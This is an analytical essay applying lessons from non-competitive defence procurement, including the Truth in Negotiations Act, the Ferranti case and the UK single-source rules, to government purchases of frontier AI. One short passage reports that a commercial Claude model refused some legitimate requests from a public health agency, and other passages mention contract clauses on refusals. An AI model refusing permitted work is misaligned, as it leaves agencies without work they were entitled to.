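# Lessons from non-competitive defence procurement for governments buying frontier AI

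## Why buying without competition is hard

Non-competitive procurement is the purchase of goods or services from a supplier that faces no rival bidder. Governments buy this way a lot in defence, where often only one company can build what they need, such as a submarine, and ministers may want that company to be domestic. These contracts are called "sole-source" in the United States and "single-source" in British law. Since the 1950s both countries have developed tools for dealing with such suppliers: duties to disclose costs, audits, rules on which costs the state will pay, profit formulas, and tests of what the supplier delivers.

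Those tools may now also help governments buy artificial intelligence from frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A ministry that has built its work around one company's model can end up with no alternative supplier. Whether rules written for defence suppliers such as shipyards suit AI developers depends first on what the rules are for.

### What a rival bidder does for the buyer

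A buyer with several bidders does not need to know what the work costs. Suppose three firms can build a radar, at costs of £80m, £90m and £100m. If the lowest-cost firm asked for £150m, either of the others could undercut it, so it cannot safely ask for much more than £90m. Bidding reveals cost information that officials did not have and limits the winner's profit to roughly its £10m cost advantage over the next firm. The winner also has a reason to deliver good work on time, because the buyer can place the next order elsewhere.

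Without the two rivals, the price stays at £150m unless the buyer can argue it down. *Review of Single Source Pricing Regulations* (Currie, 2011), a study for the British defence ministry, noted that a lone contractor can set its price without worrying about a cheaper offer, and will probably win the follow-on work even if it performs badly. Currie was certain that this cost taxpayers money, though he thought the amount was hard to measure. His team attributed about 70% of the ministry's cost overruns to single-source contracts, which made up 40% of its procurement by value. That gap overstates the effect of missing competition, since single-source contracts included the longest and most complex projects, such as nuclear submarines. Currie also blamed much of the waste on the ministry, which habitually delayed programmes to save money within the year and paid more for them later.

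Competition can also end after the contract is signed. Currie gave three main reasons for single-source buying: there was only one capable supplier, the ministry wanted to stay independent of companies under foreign influence, or it was changing a contract originally awarded through competition. In the third case, the ministry had chosen the supplier competitively but could negotiate the changes only with that supplier.

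### Two things the buyer cannot see

An official with a single quotation can judge it in two ways. Price analysis compares the price with others, such as a catalogue price or the price of an earlier order, without examining the supplier's costs. Cost analysis examines the supplier's labour hours, materials, overheads and profit item by item. Price analysis is quicker, but it needs a comparable price, and a new class of submarine has none. The official therefore turns to cost analysis and faces two separate information problems.

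The supplier knows its costs and the buyer does not, so a company that expects to do a job for £90m can quote £120m without the buyer being able to tell from the quotation. Economists call this hidden information. Currie thought it gave industry a significant advantage in setting prices. He also pointed out that contractors could pay their negotiators far more than the civil service paid its own, and then charge those salaries to the ministry as part of the contract.

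The buyer also cannot see how hard the supplier is trying, a problem economists call hidden action. A shipyard might spend two million hours on a ship that a well-run yard would finish in one and a half million. If its timesheets are genuine, an auditor can confirm that the yard worked those hours but not whether it needed to. Audit therefore helps more with the first problem than with this one.

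The main contract types divide these risks differently. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum, and the supplier bears any overrun and keeps any saving. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a profit, so the buyer bears any overrun. Under a target-price contract, the two sides agree a target cost and share any overrun or saving in agreed proportions. A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to economise, but it also rewards the supplier for padding its estimate. Cost-plus removes most of the incentive to pad, but also most of the incentive to economise. Economists have built a theory of contract choice around this trade-off.

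Both problems recur further down the supply chain. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, hires subcontractors whose prices become its costs. If it passes those prices on to the ministry, it has little reason to haggle over them.

### One buyer facing one seller

A defence ministry has some power over its suppliers because it is often the only domestic customer for what they make. Currie described firms that needed the ministry's orders and a ministry that needed their skills. In his account, the ministry was poor at using its power to lower prices, partly because it knew less about costs and partly because urgent military needs came before price. Instead, it forced changes of specification and repeated renegotiation. It paid for those changes, and they left contractors unable to plan their factories sensibly. Currie concluded that a market like this needs rules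 of engagement. The existing rules protect sellers as well as buyers, and British industry wanted a profit formula partly because it feared that the ministry would squeeze its margins.

### The American law of 1962

The United States legislated first. During the Korean War its armed forces came to rely more on negotiated contracts, in which officials bargain with chosen firms instead of opening sealed bids. In 1951 Congress gave its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the right to inspect the books of companies with such contracts. *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation* (Keller, 1968), a speech by the GAO's general counsel, describes how the GAO began an intensive review of defence contracts in 1956 and reported numerous cases of overpricing from 1957. Typically a company had overestimated costs that it already knew fairly firmly, or had left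 its most recent cost data out of its estimate.

In Keller's account, officials were buying complex, one-off items without competition, and they did not know the cost facts that the contractors knew. The audits did not show that most contractors had misled the government on purpose, or that officials had been idle.

The Air Force responded in 1958 with an early certificate in which a supplier vouched for its cost data. In October 1959 the Pentagon extended the idea to all the services, for deals above $100,000 priced mainly on the contractor's costs. But the rule included no remedy, so a firm that supplied faulty data did not have to cut its price.

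Congress first tried to tie rewards directly to contractors' effort. Representative Carl Vinson distrusted incentive contracts, which reward a company for coming in below a target cost, because a company could earn the same reward by inflating the target as by saving money. An early draft of his bill allowed the reward only for savings that came from the contractor's own efficiency. The Pentagon objected that this rule would be very hard to apply. The next draft replaced it with a requirement for certified cost data, which an auditor could check, and a price cut if the data proved inaccurate, incomplete or out of date.

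The Pentagon then argued that its own regulations made a law unnecessary. The GAO checked whether the services were following those regulations and found that in about half of the Army and Navy contracts it examined, officials had ignored the certificate rule even though it applied. That finding helped the bill considerably. The Truth in Negotiations Act became law on 10 September 1962, after senators had pressed to extend it from incentive contracts to negotiated contracts in general. Its successor is still in force, and *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*, Neenan's analysis for Congress, lists it among the Pentagon's means of deciding whether a price is "fair and reasonable".

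### The Ferranti case

In 1956 the British government placed the main contracts for components of Bloodhound, an anti-aircraft missile, with the electronics company Ferranti. They agreed the prices only in 1960 and 1961, after Ferranti had done much of the work. Parliament's auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later noticed how large Ferranti's profit was, and the government asked Sir John Lang, a former senior civil servant, to investigate.

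His figures came before the House of Commons in July 1964 (Hansard, *Ferranti Ltd Lang Report*). The agreed prices came to about £12 million and allowed a profit of 7% on cost. The work cost Ferranti about £7 million, and its profit was £5,772,964, or 82% on cost. (Cost and profit together make nearer £12.8 million, so the minister's £12 million was a round number.) The ministry had meant to allow a profit of £810,353, according to a letter from the company's chairman, Sebastian de Ferranti, printed in Hansard's *The Ferranti Bloodhound Missile Contract* (1964).

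The error began when the ministry's technical cost officers estimated direct labour, meaning the hours spent on the equipment itself, at about twice what the job needed. The ministry then added overheads such as buildings and management at around 500% of direct labour. Each pound of excess labour in the estimate therefore added about six pounds to the price, before profit.

When Ferranti revised its quotation in July 1960, it had already delivered or was making nearly three-quarters of the items covered. Lang concluded that the firm must have known the outcome within narrow limits on the first batch, and pretty accurately on the last. Ministry officials could have found out too by asking for actual figures from the finished work, but they did not. The ministry's accountants also had their own labour figure, because an overhead rate is overheads divided by direct labour, but nobody compared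 it with the technical officers' estimate.

When a supplier's costs come in below a fixed price, the buyer cannot tell from that figure whether the supplier was efficient or had padded its estimate. Ferranti delivered a new weapon on time, to a tight timetable, and said it had been exceptionally efficient because it had closed another department and moved the team across. Fixed prices are meant to reward efficiency, and Julian Amery, the Minister of Aviation, told the Commons that a good firm might fairly turn an allowed 7% profit into 15% or 20%. He also pointed to the heavy loss that Hawker Siddeley had taken on a fixed-price aircraft. But Lang found no revolutionary production process that could explain the gap between Ferranti's estimate and its costs, and efficiency cannot account for an estimate that was double the true figure. Distinguishing padding from efficiency took an inquiry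 with access to Ferranti's books, access that the company had earlier refused to a Commons committee.

The government's remedy was weak. A standard condition of the contract required fair and reasonable prices, yet Amery told the House that Ferranti had no contractual obligation to repay anything. Ferranti offered to repay £4.25 million, which left it with a profit of 21%, and the government accepted. The Treasury had already collected tax on that sum. Ferranti was to pay the remaining £2 million or so in five yearly instalments, none larger than a third of its net profit for the previous year (Hansard, 1965).

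In the same debate, Harold Wilson, then leader of the opposition, said that cost-plus contracts had a built-in tendency towards waste and that fixed prices weighted towards the contractor led to excessive profits. He proposed a joint company for each weapon, half owned by the state, so that officials would sit on the board and see the costs. Amery replied that he did not know where he would find the people, because qualified engineers were hard to tempt away from productive work into monitoring it.

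### From a gentlemen's agreement to a statute

Ferranti's was one of two overcharging scandals that led to a 1968 agreement between the Treasury and the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' body. The agreement, whose rulebook was known in the trade as the Yellow Book, lasted, with amendments, until 2014. It gave the ministry the right to "equality of information" when the two sides fixed a price, and to examine the actual costs afterwards.

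It also set profit by formula. For work on which the supplier carried risk, the rate was 11% on capital employed plus 3% on cost (Hansard 1968). For work without risk, it was 8% on capital plus up to 3% on cost for efficiency. A risk contract that cost £20m and tied up £10m of capital would earn £1.1m plus £0.6m, or 8.5% on cost. The aim was an average return of 14% on capital over three years, in line with what British manufacturers earned elsewhere. A Review Board for Government Contracts, which Hansard (1974) dates to August 1969, oversaw the arrangement.

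By 2011 Currie found that the system had deteriorated badly. The formula governed profit, which was roughly a tenth of the price, and did little to control the costs that made up the rest. Nobody had defined equality of information. The ministry had let its staff of cost analysts fall from around five hundred to not much more than half that, a saving which he thought must have cost the taxpayer dearly. No rule could change unless both the ministry and industry consented, so suppliers could veto changes to their own regulation.

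The Defence Reform Act 2014 removed the veto, put the rules for single-source pricing into law and created the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), a regulator at arm's length from the ministry. According to the SSRO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026), the office recommends the starting profit rate each year, issues guidance, receives suppliers' cost reports and rules on disputes that either side refers to it. The National Audit Office's *Improving value for money in non-competitive procurement of defence equipment* (2017) reported that the law did not give the SSRO many of the usual characteristics of an economic regulator, and that some suppliers were resisting the rules or failing to hand over cost information.

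### How much money is involved

Around half of British defence equipment spending falls under these rules, according to Pollard (2026), the minister for defence readiness and industry. Broader measures of non-competitive buying give a similar share. The Ministry of Defence paid outside organisations £40.6bn in 2024/25, and the trade outlet Defence Online reports that 45% of the ministry's payments, excluding purchases through the US government's Foreign Military Sales scheme, were made under non-competitive contracts. When Currie reported, ministers called an average of 40% too high and promised to reduce it.

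The regulated contracts are few and very large. Only 100 of the contracts placed between July 2024 and March 2026, or 4.74%, came under the regulations, according to Pollard in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Of the regulated contracts, 5% hold 72% of the value.

In July 2026 the regulator, the SSRO, published two totals for the value of contracts under the regulations. Its *Review of the Single Source Regulatory Framework* (2026) gives "over £120bn since 2015", while its announcement of the review (SSRO, 2026) gives £140.1bn. The second is better documented. According to the SSRO's *Annual qualifying defence contract statistics* (2026), it is the estimated price of all 798 contracts and subcontracts that came under the regulations between April 2015 and March 2026 and for which suppliers had sent in reports. It counts about £10.0bn of subcontracts twice, once on their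 own and once within the prime contractor's price. Without the double counting, the total is £130.2bn.

The review does not define its "over £120bn". It is most likely the same total a year earlier, which was £124.6bn in the SSRO's *Annual qualifying defence contract statistics* (2025). The SSRO also wrote of "over £124 billion" in October 2025. The figure could instead be the £121.1bn of contracts still running in 2026, but this fits less well because other figures in the review date from August 2025, when the running contracts came to well under £110bn.

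Both totals add up the latest agreed prices, including those for work still years away, rather than money spent. Only £19.1bn of the £140.1bn is for contracts that suppliers have finished.

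## How governments buy frontier AI today

Governments spend little on frontier AI compared with single-source defence contracts. Most of the AI deals date from July 2025 or later, and officials have published few of the terms. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025.

### The Pentagon's prototype agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question at a time.

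A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. When it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling.

The awards are prototype other transaction agreements, a type of contract outside the normal procurement rules. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that the safeguards in such an agreement are whatever the two sides negotiate (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026, on the wider dispute over military AI). If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can, on certain conditions, order production from the same company without a new competition, so winning a prototype agreement can be worth much more than the agreement itself.

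The contract texts stayed secret until September 2026, when The Intercept, an American news site, published documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to provide a good deal of advice through briefings on how their models perform, seminars, tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through) and forecasts of the risks future models might pose.

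Seminars and risk forecasts are much harder to price and evaluate than a submarine, which the navy can take to sea and test. All four companies also promised feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, so the firms that sell the models help to decide how much the Pentagon should rely on those models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. She wanted independent assessors instead.

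The agreements also allow the Pentagon to give the companies briefings on missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and test questions for military uses. A supplier with this information knows the Pentagon's needs better than a newcomer could.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what extra work the Pentagon ordered.

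### Moving onto classified networks

OpenAI's agreement changed again on 27 February 2026, when it was extended to classified networks. Under the new terms OpenAI places its own engineers inside the military, potentially in combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. A section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over their classified-network contracts. (Two papers that asked OpenAI to minimise refusals were drafts released in error, according to the company and the Pentagon.)

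Under the terms OpenAI has described, its models run only in the cloud, and it keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model. The contract ties its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy, which Tillipman thinks leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced tighter wording on domestic surveillance.

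On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements for "lawful operational use" with a wider group of companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop 2026). The first press release named only seven firms, and Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense 2026). Officials gave no contract values or timetable, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Pentagon presented the multi-vendor approach as a way to avoid lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave.

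The Pentagon runs a generative AI portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### A dollar per agency

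Civilian agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates for the whole federal government. In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week Anthropic offered its model, Claude, at the same price to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026. In September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency until March 2027.

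These prices are nominal. At $20 a month per person, an agency with 50,000 staff would pay $12 million a year. The announcements gave a price only for the introductory term.

Tillipman describes a later GSA draft clause for civilian contracts that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

### Britain and France

The British government began by signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, neither of which is legally binding. Modest purchases followed, and in October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 of its staff.

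A July 2025 agreement with Google Cloud came closer to the American pattern. The Guardian reported that Google would give the public sector free technology and that the government had not put the deal out to tender. Ministers wanted help escaping old IT contracts, which they called a "ball and chain". A very low price can help a customer leave one supplier but can also make it dependent on the new one.

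The Ministry of Defence has signed larger deals with Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose software can run other firms' models. It agreed a £75m deal in 2022 and a contract worth about £240m at the end of 2025, which it awarded without competition.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI company. A ministry that insists on a French frontier developer to avoid depending on foreign companies has very few to choose from, however many exist elsewhere.

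### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its break with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government falls out with an AI supplier it has come to depend on. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these prohibitions or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

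In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in the second. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

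Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, unless it agreed by 5pm on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat was consistent with his claim about other vendors, but a buyer with many alternatives would have little need for the second.

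Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei revised contract language and told him the two sides were "very close".

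Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under a defence procurement statute, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban. In the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, it challenged a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the spring, the San Francisco court suspended the measures challenged there. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during what it described as an active military conflict.

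Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk did not meet the statute's definition. By then the government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and mostly argued that it could not trust the company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

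In the Washington case, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, holding that the law left Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

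The government's supporters see the dispute as a warning about dependence. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with the president, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to block a use once the Pentagon had the model, which weakens the claim of a veto. But a supplier can still refuse to sign the next contract or provide the next model. Defence procurement's cost disclosure and profit controls were not designed for that problem, because shipyards do not usually restrict how the navy uses its ships.

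### How much competition there is

The Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from. Four companies won the 2025 awards, and when Anthropic refused the new terms, Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed to classified work. Competition affected the terms of use as well as the choice of firm. OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

Prices in the commercial market have also fallen steeply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. An agency content with last year's capability should pay much less for it this year, while one that always wants the newest model benefits less.

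Open-weight models add another source of competition. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a ministry can run a model on its own computers or have several cloud companies bid to run it. It could also keep using the model after a dispute with the developer. Two of the companies in the May agreements, NVIDIA and Reflection, work on open-weight models. However, the most capable models are closed.

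Not all eight companies on the list are rivals for secret work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, build leading models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the computing that models run on, and NVIDIA sells the chips. Reflection is a startup that NVIDIA backs. If NVIDIA raises its prices, most bidders' costs rise together, so a government cannot tell from their competing bids whether the increase was justified.

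New entrants also need time to pass security checks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Even for unclassified work, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived eight weeks later, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before they approve it for operations.

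Frontier models are also not direct replacements for one another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Developers now also supply models adapted for military use. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model while the government was defending its ban in court. Officials would have had little reason to go back to the company they had just excluded if they thought the leading models were all much the same.

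The Pentagon's move away from Claude gives a rough idea of how hard it is to switch AI suppliers. In March the Washington Post reported, in Tillipman's summary, that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the classified work was on course to leave by October. The move was therefore taking about seven months, even with an order from the Pentagon's leadership and rival companies already under contract. The San Francisco injunction, which covered some of the measures, may have slowed it. The Pentagon has not published what the move cost.

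Seven months is much shorter than the years it would take to create a second submarine builder, but it is long enough for a supplier to exploit. Suppose a rival would charge an agency $40m a year and switching to it would cost $30m once. Over three years the rival would cost $150m in total, so the incumbent could charge almost $50m a year, nearly a quarter more than the rival, and still be cheaper. The agency has several possible suppliers at the start but something closer to one afterwards, and the incumbent's power over the price depends on the cost of switching. If this inference from the few published facts is right, the defence tools matter most at renewal and for systems built deeply into classified work, and much less for an office chatbot.

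### Buying in

A supplier that expects to gain this kind of power has a reason to charge a low price at first. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main American procurement rulebook, has long called this "buying in", which means offering a price below expected cost in the hope of raising it later through contract changes or winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. It requires officials to stop suppliers from recovering these losses on later work that is subject to cost analysis.

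GSA's announcements do not use the term, so applying it to the AI deals is again an inference. The first condition, a price below cost, is easy to meet because every answer a model gives uses computing power, and serving an agency of any size costs the supplier at least a dollar a year.

It is much less clear that the developers expect to recover the loss through inflated prices. Software companies often give products away to build a habit of using them, then charge the ordinary price. An agency that moves from $1 to what a bank pays for the same service is not paying an inflated price. Officials can check its price against the commercial one, which the buyers of Bloodhound could not do. They cannot make this check when the government's version has no commercial equivalent, as may be the case for a model adapted to military work.

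Buying in relies on the customer becoming dependent on the supplier, and the Anthropic dispute accidentally tested that dependence. Civilian agencies had been able to buy Claude for $1 for about six months when the president's order came. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The agencies were obeying an order, so their speed does not prove that leaving was easy, and six months is not long to form a dependence. But their speed suggests that supplying a chatbot for civil servants' desktops gives a company little hold over an agency, at least early on. The Pentagon, whose contractors had built Claude into their own systems, needed most of a year to remove it.

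The nominal prices therefore went to the customers who could leave most easily. The Pentagon's prototype agreements are the stronger candidates for buying in, because the supplier's engineers work inside military units and a successful prototype can lead to production without a new competition. Neither the Pentagon nor the developers have published what that work costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are taking a loss on it.

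An agency can protect itself simply by fixing the price of later years in the first contract, while it still has rival suppliers to choose from. The rulebook also recommends this, in the form of priced options for the quantities the government expects to need. Falling AI prices complicate this approach, because a renewal price that looked cheap in 2025 could be well above the market by 2027. An option that the agency may decline, with a price cap tied to what commercial customers pay, would avoid that problem for any product that commercial customers also buy.

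## Certified cost data and audit

Where a model adapted to military work has no commercial price, officials have to judge the developer's costs. Unless an exemption applies, a sole-source supplier in the United States must disclose and certify its cost data, and repay money if the data were wrong. This duty comes from the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which officials and lawyers still call TINA although Congress has since renamed it.

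### Which contracts trigger the duty

The duty to provide certified cost data covers negotiated contracts for which the agency expects a single bid and a price above a threshold. For contracts entered into after 30 June 2026, the threshold is $10 million, according to the law as given in Counsel Stack's *Required cost or pricing data and certification*. For earlier contracts, the law sets $2 million, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has raised to $2.5 million for inflation.

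The old and new thresholds will both apply for years, as the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) points out. A change to a 2025 contract can still trigger the duty to submit certified cost data at $2.5 million. The FAR still showed the old threshold after the new one took effect, and the blog warned suppliers that they might have to remind officials of the new figure.

FAR's *Requiring certified cost or pricing data* (2026) requires officials to add a contract change's price increases and decreases together, rather than offset them, when checking it against the threshold. If an agency cut $6 million of engineering support from an AI contract and added $5 million of computing, the price would fall by $1 million, but the change would count as $11 million and the developer would have to certify its costs.

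Contractors do not have to submit certified cost data if there is competition, the price is fixed by law, the product is commercial or a senior official grants a waiver. A law passed in December 2025 also exempts nontraditional defense contractors, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). Most frontier AI developers can use at least one of these exemptions, so the requirements matter to them mainly as terms that a government could write into a contract, or as rules that would apply if they lost their exemption.

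Below the threshold, officials must still determine that the price is fair and reasonable, and they can ask for uncertified information such as past sales prices. The Pentagon's first commitment to OpenAI, just under $2 million, would have fallen below even the old threshold.

### Facts and judgements

The statute, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Truthful Cost or Pricing Data (Truth in Negotiations)*, defines cost or pricing data as all the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation significantly. The definition excludes judgements but includes the facts behind them. A shipyard's forecast that a hull will take 900,000 hours is a judgement, while its timesheets for the last hull are facts. Ferranti's labour records for the Bloodhound components it had already finished would also have counted as cost or pricing data.

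The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits contractors for the Pentagon. Its manual, DCAA (2025), gives examples of cost data that go well beyond accounting records, including vendors' quotations, trends in unit costs, changes in production methods, and management decisions that could significantly affect costs.

Nobody has published an application of this list to a frontier AI developer, so these examples are inferences. A developer's forecast of how many tokens an agency will use is a judgement, as is an engineer's hope that the next chip will halve the cost of inference. Usage figures from the agency's trial and test results from that chip are facts. If managers have already decided to move the agency's work to a smaller, cheaper model in the spring, that decision is also a fact, and the developer should disclose it before the two sides agree a price.

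The supplier must also submit the data or identify them specifically in writing, so that officials negotiate on an essentially equal footing. DCAA tells its auditors that making the books available does not count as submitting data. A developer could not meet the duty by giving officials a login to a billing system with billions of entries.

A supplier must also disclose any analysis it has made of its records that officials could not make themselves, though it does not have to produce new analysis for the government. Most developers presumably calculate what it costs them to serve a million tokens. Under this rule, they would have to give the buyer that calculation along with the raw logs.

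### The certificate and its date

The supplier sends its cost data with its proposal, and DCAA may audit the proposal before officials negotiate. If an official learns at this stage that a figure is wrong, FAR's *Defective certified cost or pricing data* (2026) requires the official to tell the supplier at once, even when the mistake favours the government. FAR's *Contract Pricing* also requires officials to price each contract separately, without considering profits or losses on others.

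Once the two sides agree a price, the supplier signs a certificate stating that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the data were accurate, complete and current on the day of the agreement. The two sides can choose an earlier date, but it must be as close to that day as practicable.

The requirement that cost data be "current" would put a heavy burden on an AI developer. DCAA's audits of proposals took 96 days on average in the 2024 financial year, according to its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). Even at the slowest of Epoch AI's estimated rates, the price of a given level of AI performance would drop by more than 40% in that time. Much of that fall comes from newer models, so the cost of running a particular model should fall more slowly. Still, a figure that was accurate in the proposal could be badly out of date by the time the parties agreed on a price, and the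 developer would have to correct it.

The duty ends after that day. If a developer on a fixed-price contract finds cheaper chips a week later, it keeps the saving. The statute therefore covers what the supplier disclosed at one moment and does not limit its profit.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer agrees a fixed price for running its model on 10 million hours of rented chips, with a 10% profit. It certifies that the chips cost $3.00 an hour, but it had signed a lease at $2.40 a few weeks before the agreement.

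| | As certified | As signed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental per chip-hour | $3.00 | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Cost of 10 million hours | $30.0m | $24.0m | $6.0m |
| Profit at 10% | $3.0m | $2.4m | $0.6m |
| Price | $33.0m | $26.4m | $6.6m |

The government can cut the price by $6.6 million, because the statute removes the profit on the false cost as well as the cost itself. To support the claim, DCAA requires its auditors to establish five points:

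- The lease rate meets the definition of cost or pricing data.
- The signed lease existed, and the developer could reasonably have produced it, before the parties agreed the price.
- The developer did not disclose the lease, and the officials did not actually know about it.
- The officials relied on the $3.00 figure.
- That reliance raised the price.

The lease itself would settle the first two points, but reliance is harder to prove, and its absence is a valid defence. If the officials ignored the developer's cost figures and worked from its commercial price list, the government would have no claim under the statute. Officials protect themselves by recording in the negotiation file which figures they used.

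Congress ruled out several other defences. A supplier cannot argue that the price would have been the same anyway because it was the only source or had the stronger bargaining position. Otherwise a sole supplier could always say that the buyer had no choice, and the law would fail in the cases that need it. A supplier also cannot rely on a missing certificate or argue that officials should have spotted the error. Under this last rule, the British ministry's failure to ask for actual figures would not have protected Ferranti.

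The developer may offset the claim with its own mistakes that lowered the price. If it had also left out a $1 million pay rise already agreed for its support engineers, the correct price would have been $1.1 million higher, and the reduction would fall to $5.5 million. It would have to certify that it was entitled to the offset and prove that the pay data were available before the agreement. It would lose the offset if it had known, when signing the cost data certificate, that the certificate was false.

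The developer owes interest from the day of the overpayment to the day of repayment, at a rate the Treasury sets. At an assumed 7% a year, two years' simple interest on the full $6.6 million comes to about $0.9 million. If the developer knew the data were defective, it also owes a further sum equal to the overpayment, which brings the total to about $14.1 million.

A developer that lied also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. The government can recover three times its loss, or $19.8 million here, plus a penalty for each false claim.

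Small errors matter on large contracts. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Contracting Professionals Smart Guide*, DCAA's rule of thumb is normally to ignore a price adjustment below 5% of the contract price or $50,000, whichever is less. An error of one cent an hour over 10 million hours comes to $110,000 with profit, which is above that threshold.

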